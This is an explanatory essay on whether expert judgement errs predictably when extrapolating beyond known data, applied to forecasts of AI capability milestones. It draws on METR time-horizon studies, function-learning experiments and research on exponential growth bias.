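# Expert judgement beyond the observed range in forecasts of technology and AI milestones

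## Interpolation, extrapolation and the claim about experts

Interpolation means estimating a value between known ones, and extrapolation means estimating a value beyond them. A common claim is that expert judgement works well for interpolation and badly for extrapolation. A stronger version adds that the errors in extrapolation tend to go in one direction, so anyone who knew the direction could correct for them. Forecasts of when an AI system will first do something that no system has done are an obvious place to try such a correction, since nobody can yet check them against the outcome.

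Suppose an engineer has good records of how often one type of pump fails when it runs at 20, 40 and 80 °C. Each of these three cases is a reference point, meaning a case whose true value the forecaster knows. The observed range is the span between the lowest and highest reference points, here 20 to 80 °C. Estimating the failure rate at 60 °C is interpolation, and estimating it at 120 °C is extrapolation. *Extrapolation*, a reference entry from the engineering society IEEE, also places the boundary at the edge of the observed data. The range is always a range of the quantity that the estimate depends on, which for the pumps is temperature.

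Bias is error that tends in one direction, as when an engineer guesses below the measured failure rate for nine pump types out of ten. Random error falls on both sides, with about as many guesses too high as too low. The difference matters most when many people forecast the same thing. If n people make independent estimates, each with the same bias b and a random scatter of typical size σ, the expected squared error of their average is b² + σ²/n. If 100 such people forecast a date with a bias of 3 years and a scatter of 6 years, averaging reduces the scatter to 0.6 years but leaves the 3-year bias unchanged.

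Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, if an engineer gives each of many pumps a 20% chance of failing this year, about one in five should fail. Only a set of forecasts can show calibration, because a single 20% forecast is compatible with either outcome.

### Two curves through the same three points

Suppose the reference points are (0, 1), (2, 4) and (4, 16). The curves 2^x and 1.125x² − 0.75x + 1 both pass through them.

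| x | 2^x | 1.125x² − 0.75x + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 37 |
| 8 | 256 | 67 |

Within the observed range, the curves differ by less than 1, though at x = 1 the difference is already a sizeable percentage error. At x = 8, they differ by a factor of almost four.

A fourth measurement at x = 3 would separate these two curves if it were precise enough to tell 8 from 8.9, but other curves would still fit all four points. For example, 2^x + 0.1·x(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) agrees with 2^x at each of them, yet reaches 352 at x = 8 instead of 256. A similar term can be constructed for any finite number of measurements. Data inside the range can therefore eliminate candidate curves but cannot determine which of the remaining ones to extend. That choice has to come from knowledge of the mechanism or experience with similar cases,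 which experts can supply.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025), a paper on machine learning in science, recommends avoiding extrapolation where possible by collecting enough data to turn the question into one of interpolation. No such data exist yet for a capability that no AI system has shown.

The two-curve problem has a close counterpart in AI. METR, a research non-profit, measures an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human would need. METR found that time horizons had grown exponentially, by a roughly constant percentage per month. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted S-shaped curves, which rise steeply and then level off, to METR's figures for 15 leading systems released up to November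 2025. A single S-curve put the turning point in June 2025. They also fitted a more elaborate model, which multiplies one S-curve for basic language-model capability by another for trained reasoning. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

Both S-shaped models fit the data more closely than METR's exponential does, but this is weak evidence for them. Ge and colleagues measured the fit on the same 15 systems they used to draw the curves, the two-part model has more adjustable parameters, and METR fitted its line by a different criterion. Ge and colleagues concede that the data alone cannot rule out either view. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe METR's chart as still showing an exponential rise at its last entry, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, in May 2026. That is hard to reconcile with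 a single S-curve that turned in mid-2025, but it does not rule out the two-part model, because the chart ends shortly before the projections separate.

Estimates inside the observed range can also be difficult. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that the relation is nearly flat between 2 and 30 human minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The linear assumption was wrong well inside the observed range, but the error could be detected because METR had run many tasks of that length. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason for the relation to continue in the same way beyond that point.

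### Time and capability

People use "extrapolation" in two senses. Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, explains it as predicting future data from past data, so the variable being extended is time. The American Meteorological Society's *Extrapolation* gives both a general sense, extending a relationship beyond the range that knowledge covers, and a forecaster's sense, projecting the position of a weather pattern from its recent motion. If a storm has crossed the plains at 40 km/h, the forecaster projects a new position for tomorrow using a speed that has already been observed.

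Here, a forecast is an interpolation if it concerns a level of capability within the range already seen, and an extrapolation if that level is outside the range. The distinction can't rest on time alone, because every forecast goes beyond the data in time. All forecasts would then be extrapolations, and the claim about experts could not distinguish between them.

Some forecasts go beyond the data only in time. An example is a forecast of when a model small enough to run on a phone will reach half the longest time horizon that METR has measured in any system, since that capability is within the observed range. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by contrast, extends the trend to a horizon of one month, or about 167 working hours. That is more than five times the length of the longest tasks in METR's suite, so the forecast goes beyond the data in both time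 and capability. According to the paper, real forecasts will err by more than its simple projection suggests.

Some estimates concern capability rather than dates. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), researchers asked experts how likely an attacker would be to develop and deploy malware successfully with the help of an AI that could solve particular cybersecurity exercises. They then drew a smooth curve through the answers to cover exercises of intermediate difficulty. This is interpolation numerically, but the points on the curve are experts' guesses rather than reference points in the sense used here, and interpolating between them does not correct them.

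The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is harder to apply when an estimate depends on many quantities. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use the standard definition for that case: a new point counts as interpolation if it falls inside the convex hull of the data. With two variables, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. They argue that with more than about 100 variables, a new point almost never falls inside it. With 99 past cases, a new case drawn from the same source has a 98% chance of falling between the previous extremes on any one variable. The chance that it does so on all of 100 independent variables is 0.98^100, or about 13%, and the convex hull is a far stricter test.

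Anyone who counts every feature of a forecast will classify all forecasts as extrapolation. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the definition is a doubtful guide to how well a learning system copes with new cases. Judgements about experts therefore require naming the one or two quantities that an estimate really depends on, and that choice is open to dispute. The phone forecast is inside the range if only the time horizon matters, but it may well be outside if what matters is the time horizon relative to the size of the model.

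### Who counts as an expert

Studies define "expert" differently. In one survey of AI forecasts, which Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews, an expert was anyone with a paper at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. The malware study invited twenty people who knew both AI and cybersecurity, and seven of them answered every question. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, uses the word for any specialist in a field of engineering relevant to the product under assessment. All three definitions select people for their knowledge of a subject, without considering how well they have forecast anything.

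Forecasting tournaments instead identify superforecasters, people with high measured accuracy on earlier questions, whatever their profession. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, finds no empirical basis for deciding which kind of skill deserves more weight in forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted the report, and RAND researchers directed and checked it.

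Strigini draws on research in psychology to explain why knowing a subject differs from being skilled at forecasting it. On this account, experts know many rules for solving problems and are good at recognising which one fits a problem. When none fits and they must reason from first principles, they make the same kinds of mistakes as everyone else. Their typical error is to apply a well-learned rule in the wrong situation.

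Strigini also argues that engineers can develop trustworthy intuitions about reliability only if they have seen a large and fair sample of similar cases, learned the right answers afterwards, and had information that bears on those answers. An expert might state that a piece of safety-critical software will probably fail less than once in 10⁹ hours of running time, or about 114,000 years. For experience to support this statement, the expert would have to know several similar products that had convincingly shown such a rate, and hardly anyone could. Strigini thinks an expert who predicts that the software will miss the target deserves more trust, because experts have probably seen projects fall short.

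Forecasters of AGI have a similar difficulty with feedback. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a resolved forecast of AGI to learn from, and that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long and vague ones. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, observes more generally that experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no earlier data to calibrate on. This difficulty makes their forecasts unreliable, but showing that they are biased would take a further argument.

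### The argument in four premises

That further argument has four premises. Each appears below with the kind of finding that would refute it.

1. *Experts are accurate between reference points they know.* Large or one-sided errors by experts who had good reference points on both sides of the value would refute this. Laboratory studies of learning and records of equipment failures both offer tests.

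2. *Outside those reference points, experts err in a consistent direction.* Errors that scatter evenly on both sides would refute this, however large they were. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has asserted a version of the premise for its own field: published predictions lean towards early dates, by roughly decades. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests a cause, namely that people who expect fast progress are likelier to go into AI research in the first place. A result such as Asterisk's tally for one survey, with six milestones dated too early and six too late, would count against the premise if those milestones lay outside the range that the experts knew.

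3. *Forecasts of unprecedented AI capabilities lie outside the observed range.* To refute this, one would have to find a quantity that governs the milestone and on which the milestone already falls inside the range. Suppose month-long software projects turned out to be chains of day-long tasks and nothing more. A forecast about them would then depend on reliability at day-long tasks, which testers can measure now.

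4. *What holds in the fields studied carries over to AI.* A different pattern of error among AI forecasters, under comparable conditions, would refute this. So would proof that the pattern elsewhere depends on some condition that AI lacks. Jackson and colleagues name one candidate: in nuclear and aerospace engineering, analysts can specify and bound the ways in which a system fails, and for the most advanced general-purpose AI they cannot. Their concern is the assessment of risk, so its bearing on forecasts of dates is indirect.

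The conclusion is that forecasts of unprecedented AI capabilities err in a predictable direction.

Strictly, this follows even without the premise that experts are accurate between reference points. The premise matters because if experts erred just as much, and in the same direction, inside the range, the novelty of an AI milestone would make no difference, and we could correct every forecast using the ordinary record of expert error.

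A consistent direction of error can also be used to correct forecasts only if it is the same from field to field and someone translates it from quantities into dates. That translation can reverse the sign, because an underestimate can make the predicted date too late or too early, depending on what was underestimated. Suppose a milestone is three doublings away and the true doubling time is four months, so that it arrives in a year. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of eight months will name a date one year too late. Another forecaster who has the pace right but underestimates how demanding the milestone is, and thinks it only two doublings away, will name a date four months too early.

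## How people extend a learned relation beyond its examples

The first two premises are that experts are accurate between known points and err in one direction outside them. Both are hard to test on real forecasts because nobody controls which cases a forecaster has seen. Psychologists can control this in function-learning experiments. A participant sees an input, predicts the output, learns the right answer, and repeats this until the predictions are good. The experimenter then presents new inputs, some inside the trained range and some outside it. Because the experimenter chose the function, they can calculate the error in every answer.

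In *Extrapolation: The Sine Qua Non for Abstraction in Function Learning* (DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel, 1997), 108 undergraduates at Purdue University learned how an unnamed substance affects arousal. On each of 200 training trials, a bar on a screen showed a dose between 0 and 100. The student set a second bar to the arousal they expected, on a scale from 0 to 250, and a third bar then showed the correct level. All training doses lay between 30 and 70. Each student learned one of three functions:

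- a straight line, y = 2.2x + 30
- a parabola, y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12, which peaks at a dose of 50
- an exponential curve that rises towards 200 and flattens out.

Growth along this exponential curve slows down, although "exponential" usually suggests growth that speeds up. Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues call the curve negatively accelerated in *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs by Humans*.

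After training, the students predicted arousal for 45 new doses without feedback: 15 inside the trained range, 15 below it and 15 above it. Their average error was 2.4 units at the end of training and 3.2 on new doses inside the range. Outside the range, the errors were clearly larger. At both ends, the students' predictions were on average too low for the straight line and too high for the parabola and the exponential curve. Inside the range, DeLosh and colleagues found no such difference between the functions.

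Students saw 8, 20 or 50 distinct doses in training, repeated as needed to give everyone 200 trials. The number of doses made no reliable difference to the test results, inside or outside the range. A second experiment with 24 students changed the cover story to one about a plant hormone and plant height, and the students were not told that inputs and outputs were related. These students overestimated the parabola by about as much as the first group had.

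### A straight line from the edge of the range

DeLosh and colleagues explain the errors with a model called EXAM, short for extrapolation-association model. It assumes that people store examples rather than a formula, and that they work out each new answer in three steps:

1. Recall the example whose input is closest to the new one.
2. Recall the examples on either side of it, and take the slope between them. At the edge of the range, which has a neighbour on one side only, take the slope between the last two examples.
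3. Start from the closest example and continue in a straight line with that slope.

In symbols, if the closest example is (xᵢ, yᵢ), the answer for a new input x is

y = yᵢ + (x − xᵢ) · (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ₋₁)/(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁).

For the parabola, the highest training dose is 70, where the curve has a value of about 177 and a slope of −3.33. A straight line with this slope falls by 100 over the next 30 units of dose, to about 77 at a dose of 100. The parabola keeps getting steeper, so its true value there is about 2.

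The highest test dose was 99, where the line gives 80 and the parabola about 10. The 29 students who extrapolated at both ends averaged 81.0 at the high extreme, almost exactly on the line. At the low extreme the line also gives 80, since the parabola is symmetrical, but these students averaged 62.6. They had therefore picked up some of the bend there, though they were still more than 50 units too high. Adding back two students who did not extrapolate at either end raises the averages to 88.7 and 71.7. (EXAM's own line is slightly shallower than the exact slope at 70, because it runs through the last two examples. In the 20-dose training set these were 68.5 and 70, and the line through them reaches about 84 at a dose of 99.)

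A straight line that continues a downward-bending curve from its edge always lies above the curve. The parabola and the flattening exponential both bend downwards, so a habit of extending curves in a straight line accounts for the overestimates at both ends of both functions. For the exponential, people who overestimate at high doses miss the slowdown. The same habit would lead people to underestimate a curve that bends upwards. Underestimates of exponential growth fit that prediction, but DeLosh and colleagues did not test an upward-bending curve.

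The second premise therefore needs a condition, because the error from continuing in a straight line has a predictable direction only for someone who knows which way the true curve bends. In real forecasts, people often disagree about that. A forecaster who extends METR's time horizons, measured in hours, in a straight line will forecast too low if growth stays exponential and may forecast too high if growth is levelling off. The error also depends on the scale, because exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart and the same habit would continue it correctly.

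EXAM explains the results for the linear function less well. Continuing the line at the correct slope would have produced no error, but the students' answers fell below it at both ends. Above 70 their answers rose too slowly, and below 30 they dropped too fast, so a general tendency to underestimate change does not explain the pattern either. EXAM can produce the shortfall at high doses if learning is slow. The model's answers start at zero and climb towards the correct values, and those for the outermost examples lag behind because these examples have neighbours on only one side. With faster learning, the model continues the line. Even with slow learning, it matched the students less well at the low end.

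It still did better than the competing models. DeLosh and colleagues set each model's parameters from the last 50 training trials and did not adjust them to the test answers. A model that learns a polynomial formula reproduced the line and the parabola outside the range, so it made none of the students' errors on them. A purely associative model, which answers with blends of remembered outputs, gave answers that barely went beyond the range of outputs it had learned. A third model, which fits polynomials to logarithms, erred in the wrong direction in several places.

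In a different kind of task, people also transfer knowledge less well outside their experience. In *Are we really Bayesian?*, Lin, Do and colleagues (2024) asked participants to use five splash marks to locate a coin that someone had thrown into a pond. A good guess combines the splashes with knowledge of where this thrower's coins usually land, and relies less on the splashes when they are widely scattered. One group trained with narrow and wide scatter and then saw medium scatter, while the other trained with narrow and medium scatter and then saw wide scatter, which was outside the range it had trained on.

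The researchers measured how far people changed their reliance on the splashes, as a share of the change an ideal reasoner would make given that person's own earlier estimates. The median was 0.85 for the group that met medium scatter, which was inside the range, and 0.35 for the group that met wide scatter, which was outside it. That difference could be chance (p = 0.08), but a larger second sample gave 0.84 and 0.40 (p = 0.02). Outside the range, the typical participant adjusted in the right direction but less than half as far as they should have. The comparison is imperfect because individual scores varied widely even inside the range and the two groups faced different new conditions.

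### Extrapolation as a matter of prior beliefs

In EXAM, people extrapolate by applying a straight-line procedure. Other psychologists treat extrapolation as inference, in which people combine the examples with their expectations about what relations usually look like. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a function f after training is proportional to P(examples | f) × P(f), where P(f) is the prior probability of f, meaning its probability before training.

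Examples cannot change the odds between two functions that fit them equally well. Suppose someone sees three points that lie on both 2^x and a parabola. If they considered 2^x three times as likely as the parabola before seeing the points, they should still do so afterward. Their forecast for x = 8 therefore depends mostly on their prior.

Griffiths, Lucas and colleagues (2008), in *Modeling human function learning with Gaussian processes*, gave this idea a mathematical form. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel is a formula for how strongly the output at one input should resemble the output at another. In one common kernel, the resemblance falls with distance d as exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly it fades. Suppose a single precise measurement comes out 10 units above the expected average. At a distance of ℓ, the model predicts about 6 units above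 average, and at 3ℓ only about 0.1. Far from the data, the prediction returns to the average expected beforehand. With a kernel that favours straight lines, the model would instead continue a trend.

Griffiths and colleagues show that learning a rule and relying on similarity to past examples can be two ways of describing the same calculation. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) develop this account in *A rational model of function learning*. *A Self-Supervised Framework for Function Learning and Extrapolation* (2021) calls Gaussian processes the dominant framework in the field but notes that the results depend on which kernels the modeller chooses.

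That dependence makes the framework hard to refute. A modeller who chooses the kernel after seeing people's answers can fit errors in many directions, whereas EXAM would have failed if the students had followed the parabola down. In *The Human Kernel*, Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) worked backwards from people's extrapolations to their expectations. They report that Gaussian processes with standard kernels do poorly on some extrapolation problems that people find trivial. Human expectations must therefore be richer than those kernels allow.

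An experiment on iterated learning provides independent evidence that people expect straight lines. In it, 288 psychology students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette formed 32 chains of nine. The first student in each chain learned 50 pairs of numbers, displayed as the lengths of bars, and then answered 50 test questions without feedback. Each student's answers became the next student's training material, though the students did not know this. Eight chains started from a rising line, eight from a falling line, eight from a U-shaped curve and eight from random pairs.

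After a few students, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on a rising straight line. Three settled on a falling line, and one had not settled by the ninth student. Even chains that started with random pairs usually settled on a line.

Bayes' rule predicts that such chains should end up reflecting the learners' prior beliefs. Suppose one generation of learners holds each hypothesis j with its prior probability P(j). These learners produce data d with probability Σⱼ P(d | j)P(j), which is just P(d). If learners in the next generation choose hypothesis i with probability P(i | d), their overall chance of choosing it is

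Σ_d P(i | d)P(d) = P(i).

The prior therefore stays the same from one generation to the next, and under fairly general conditions chains with other starting points converge on it. This assumes that people learn roughly according to Bayes' rule. The training inputs also covered nearly the whole scale, so the students hardly had to extrapolate. The experiment supports the claim that people expect rising straight lines, but it doesn't show how strongly this expectation affects their answers outside the range they were trained on.

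If experts learn partly from each other's forecasts, their agreement may come from a shared expectation rather than from the evidence.

Some people extend a curved relation as a curve rather than a straight line. Narain, Smeets and colleagues (2014), in *Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle*, had participants shoot at a target that appeared briefly after a delay. The delay was a linear, quadratic or cubic function of the target's horizontal position. At positions left out of training, the true type of function predicted participants' shots better than the rival models did, including one that extended straight segments. Most participants could also pick out the right graph afterwards.

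In a second experiment, where the function changed along the way, people favoured the simplest function that fitted and learned simple functions faster. These results suggest that people can infer a curve when they have reason to consider one. However, the first experiment had only six participants. Its tests beyond the trained range used the linear and cubic functions, so it does not contradict the overshoot that DeLosh and colleagues found for the parabola.

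### Differences that only extrapolation reveals

People differ widely in how they extrapolate, and averages do not show this. Of the 36 students who learned the parabola in the first experiment by DeLosh and colleagues, 29 extrapolated at both low and high doses, and some of them followed the true curve closely. Five extrapolated only at low doses. The other two stayed within the range of outputs they had learned and gave flat answers however far the dose moved. Performance in training or within the range of training doses did not distinguish the three groups.

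Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, found an even sharper split in a task with a V-shaped function. Participants recruited online learned how much of one fictional element a Martian organism releases after absorbing another. Training inputs ran from 80 to 120, with the bottom of the V at 100, and tests outside that range used inputs from 50 to 75 and from 125 to 150. Of the 71 people who learned the examples well enough to be included, 43 were example learners, whose answers outside the range stayed roughly flat, and 16 continued the two arms of the V.

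The remaining 12 gave zigzag answers, as if the slope reversed every 20 units. A zigzag fits every training example exactly as well as the V does, so the researchers scored these people as rule learners too. Their answers were badly wrong when measured against the V, but they could not have learned this from the training examples.

A preference for rules or examples seems to carry over between tasks. Herzog and Goldwater tested the same people on sorting shapes, sorting invented words and matching pictures. The results tended to correlate with each other but were unrelated to working memory, the capacity to hold several items in mind at once. People do not always choose their approach deliberately. Of 44 people asked about the shape task, 39 said they had looked for a rule, but only 22 said they had found one.

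Memory for the examples does not explain all such differences. In *Function estimation*, Little, Shiffrin and Laham (2024) gave students printed scatterplots and asked them to draw the function behind the points. The students could see all the data, yet some drew smooth overall trends and others followed the local ups and downs.

An expert's good record inside the observed range is weak evidence of skill outside it. Two specialists can agree on every familiar case and still differ widely on an unfamiliar one. A panel's average error may then depend on how many members continue a trend and how many keep their forecasts close to known cases.

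### From students to experts

None of these experiments tested specialists on a subject they knew. The participants were mostly students, and the tasks were designed to keep them from using what they already knew. The Purdue students had no reason to expect arousal to fall at high doses of "Substance X", whereas a pharmacologist might well expect a drug's effect to level off or reverse. An engineer estimating a pump's failure rate at 120 °C can consider whether a seal melts below that temperature.

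In laboratory experiments, prior knowledge can help or hinder people as they learn a relation. According to Busemeyer and colleagues, people learn best when the variables' labels suggest the right pattern and worst when they suggest the wrong one. If the labels are "price" and "quality", for instance, people expect a rising relation and learn a falling one less well. With feedback, they gradually correct the mistake. Outside the observed range there is no feedback, so an expert with the wrong theory could keep extrapolating confidently in the wrong direction.

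Some indirect evidence favours experts. *A Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of the uses of cognitive psychology in education, reports that experts are more likely to notice deep similarities between problems, while novices attend to surface ones. Herzog and Goldwater also describe earlier studies of university biology and chemistry courses, in which rule learners and example learners did equally well on exam questions about material they had already seen, but rule learners did better on questions that applied it to something new. If training in a field makes people look for rules, experts should extrapolate better than the average Purdue student did. This evidence may not carry over to technology forecasting, though, because exam questions have known answers and the rules come from settled theory.

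The students may be a better guide to how experts judge a case that no established theory covers. In Strigini's account of expertise, experts who lack a fitting rule make the same mistakes as everyone else, which implies that they too would fall back on simple continuations. This is plausible, but confirming it would require an experiment that gives specialists problems from their own field, on both sides of the range they know.

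The evidence that people are accurate inside the range does not automatically apply to experts. The Purdue students learned a noise-free function of one variable and received 200 immediate, exact corrections. Few experts learn under such favourable conditions, and their feedback may be sparse, late or wrong. An expert who does badly between known cases might therefore lack good feedback rather than the ability to interpolate.

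## How people extend growth trends

If people extend curves in a straight line, they should underestimate exponential growth, which bends upwards. Researchers have found that people usually do underestimate it, and call this tendency exponential growth bias.

In the best-known experiment, from 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people five yearly values, each about e (2.72) times the one before, and asked for the value five years later. The correct answer was e⁵, or about 148, times the last value shown. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants answered less than half the correct value. Two-thirds answered less than a tenth of it, so they expected less than a 15-fold rise.

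Critics have since faulted the design and argued, among other things, that Wagenaar and Sagaria miscalculated the correct answer. Such an error would change the percentages but is unlikely to explain the underestimation. Even if the correct value were half what they used, two-thirds of the participants would still have answered below a fifth of it.

More seriously, five values do not determine a curve. Someone who gave a low answer may have understood exponential growth but doubted that it would last. Later experimenters therefore stated the growth rate, and most of their participants still answered too low.

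Wagenaar and his colleagues described the low answers with a formula. If the true growth factor per period is e^b, people continue the series as if it were α·e^(βb). Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, put α at 1 or slightly more and β typically below 0.2. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, a person who sees a quantity multiply by 2.72 each year continues it as if it multiplied by 1.22. Over five years, they would expect 2.7-fold growth instead of 148-fold. As the title states, showing people more data points did not improve their extrapolations.

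Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, disputed the formula. He reanalysed an experiment on rising prices and found that a polynomial, a curve built from powers such as x², matched people's answers better than a weakened exponential did. Someone who uses a weakened exponential expects a growth rate that is too low but constant. Someone who follows the curve x² expects percentage growth to fade, because the curve grows by 21% between x = 10 and x = 11 but by only about 10% between x = 20 and x = 21.

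The same error appears in estimates of the recent past. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020), participants guessed the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the five days up to 21 March 2020. Their average guesses formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. This suggests that people have difficulty with the shape of the curve as well as with predicting the future. It does not refute the premise that people are accurate between reference points, because many participants may not have known any of the daily figures.

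### Axes, percentages and doubling times

How much people underestimate growth depends on how the data are shown. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots, either by pointing at the graph or by naming a number. People extended straight lines precisely and almost without bias, but underestimated exponential growth when the points scattered around the curve. They tended to treat the exponential as a quadratic curve, which agrees with Jones. The bias was smaller when the points lay exactly on the curve, when the vertical axis was logarithmic, and among people who knew more mathematics.

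Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so a reader can extend it with a ruler without needing any intuition for exponentials. But if growth is about to level off, extending the line gives a forecast that is too high.

Logarithmic axes have another drawback. The editorial *Highlights in psychology* summarises an experiment from *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023). With a logarithmic axis, people made more mistakes describing what a graph showed than with an ordinary axis, but fewer mistakes predicting where growth would go. A brief mathematics lesson reduced both kinds of mistake.

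The way growth is described also affects how people extend it. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele asked 227 people, almost all Swiss university students, about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease (*Intuition and exponential growth*, 2021). One group read the daily percentage growth in cases. The other read how many days cases took to double, which described practically the same growth. Everyone estimated the number of cases after 30 days under both slow and fast growth, and how many cases the country would avoid by slowing from the fast rate to the slow one.

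| Question | Correct answer | Median, percentage wording | Median, doubling-time wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth: 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Fast growth: 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | about 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing the growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

When growth was expressed as a percentage, 90% of the students underestimated the fast growth, compared with 67% when it was expressed as a doubling time. This is probably because people can count doublings. In the fast case, cases double every three days, so 30 days bring ten doublings and multiply the cases by 1,024. In the slow case, cases double 3.75 times in 30 days, and rounding this up to four gives about 15,600 cases, close to the median answer.

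The question stated the growth rate, so the students did not have to judge whether the growth would last. Schonger and Sele asked them to answer intuitively and without a calculator, and the students' pay did not depend on accuracy. The experiment therefore measures intuition rather than the best that the students could do. Most of them also knew that people underestimate such growth, since 83% of the percentage group and 91% of the doubling-time group thought that the other participants would answer too low.

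The question about slowing the disease gave the worst results. A student's answer to it should equal the difference between their answers for fast and slow growth. Most students gave a smaller number, so they undervalued the change in growth rate even relative to their own estimates. Schonger and Sele did not ask about growth that speeds up, but the same arithmetic applies. If a doubling time falls from eight months to four, an eightfold increase over two years becomes a 64-fold one. A forecaster who neglects the acceleration will predict far too little growth, even if the original doubling time was correct.

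Knowing the direction of this bias is not enough to correct for it. Suppose a researcher uses the median answer to the 9% question, 5,000 cases, to predict the median answer to the 26% question. In Wagenaar's formula with α = 1, an answer of 5,000 implies a β of about 0.63, which gives about 78,000 cases at 26%. Schonger and Sele also describe a model by Levy and Tasoff, in which people blend exponential growth with straight-line growth. In that model, an answer of 5,000 implies a blend that is 15% exponential, which gives about 157,000 cases at 26%. The actual median was 15,000, so both predictions are several times too high, although the students, the disease and the wording were the same for both questions.

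People seem to find questions about time easier than questions about amounts. In their earlier analysis of the experiment, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), Schonger and Sele included groups who estimated how much time the measures would gain instead of how many cases they would avoid. They report exponential growth bias for the questions about cases and treat asking about time as a way to reduce it.

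Forecasts of AI milestones are also about dates, and a large error in an amount can correspond to a modest error in a date. The median student's estimate for day 30 was 15,000 cases, which was too low by a factor of 67. At 26% growth a day, the disease reaches 15,000 cases on day 12, so the estimate was 18 days behind.

People also misjudge exponential growth less when it is presented as a decline. Growth in computations per dollar, for example, can be expressed as a fall in dollars per computation. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) gave people declining series for 1971 to 1975 and asked them to predict the 1980 values if nothing stopped the trend. The bias was much smaller than with rising series.

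### Mathematical training and expertise

It is unclear whether specialists do better. Ciccione and colleagues found less bias among people who knew more mathematics. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues found no such difference before the short lesson, but people with more mathematical education learned more from it. The protocol for a systematic review, *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (2022), cites reports of the bias among people with advanced mathematical education. Mathematical training may mainly help people who take the time to use it.

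A calculator would remove the arithmetic errors people make about exponential growth, but not conceptual ones, such as misunderstanding how the growth works. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) separate the two kinds of error in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*. Their participants strongly overestimated the accuracy of their own intuition, and were willing to pay more for help with the arithmetic than it was worth to them.

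There is little direct evidence on experts. Schonger and Sele cite a 2009 article by Christandl and Fetchenhauer on how laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth. Economists are familiar with economic growth, so this counts against the idea that knowing a field is enough to prevent the bias. But the article did not test trained forecasters by having them extend a trend from their own field and later comparing their forecasts with the outcome, and neither did any of the experiments described here.

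Professional forecasters also work under different conditions from the Swiss students. An AI researcher can use a spreadsheet to work out where a given doubling time leads, and probably will, so mistakes in compounding should play a small part in published forecasts. But a spreadsheet cannot show whether growth will continue at the same rate, and experts may well give low forecasts because they expect it to slow down.

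### When it is sensible to damp a trend

Trend damping means forecasting a weaker continuation of a trend than the data show. Psychologists long explained it by saying that people start from the last value and do not adjust far enough from it. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, tested this explanation against two others. People might have learned from life how trends usually develop, or their forecasts might drift towards the average trend they have seen during the experiment.

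In the first experiment, participants saw graphs of 50 past sales figures and clicked where they expected the next eight. Each series followed the curve y = 50 + 300(x/50)^k, with random noise added. The curve flattens if k is below 1, is straight if k equals 1, and steepens if k is above 1. After each forecast, they saw the actual values.

The 662 people in the analysis forecast too low for most of the steeper curves, as the older explanation predicts. But they forecast too high for the curves that flattened most, which Harvey and Reimers call anti-damping. Too little adjustment cannot explain anti-damping, because someone who adjusts too little from the last value of a rising series will always end up below the curve. Noisier data made both errors larger.

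People also gave higher forecasts for the same curve if the other graphs they had seen were steeper. A second experiment, which used straight lines and paid a bonus for accuracy, had similar results. Participants made shallow lines too steep and steep lines too shallow. Ciccione and colleagues, by contrast, found that people's forecasts for straight lines were almost unbiased. The range of slopes in each experiment may explain the difference, but nobody has shown that it does.

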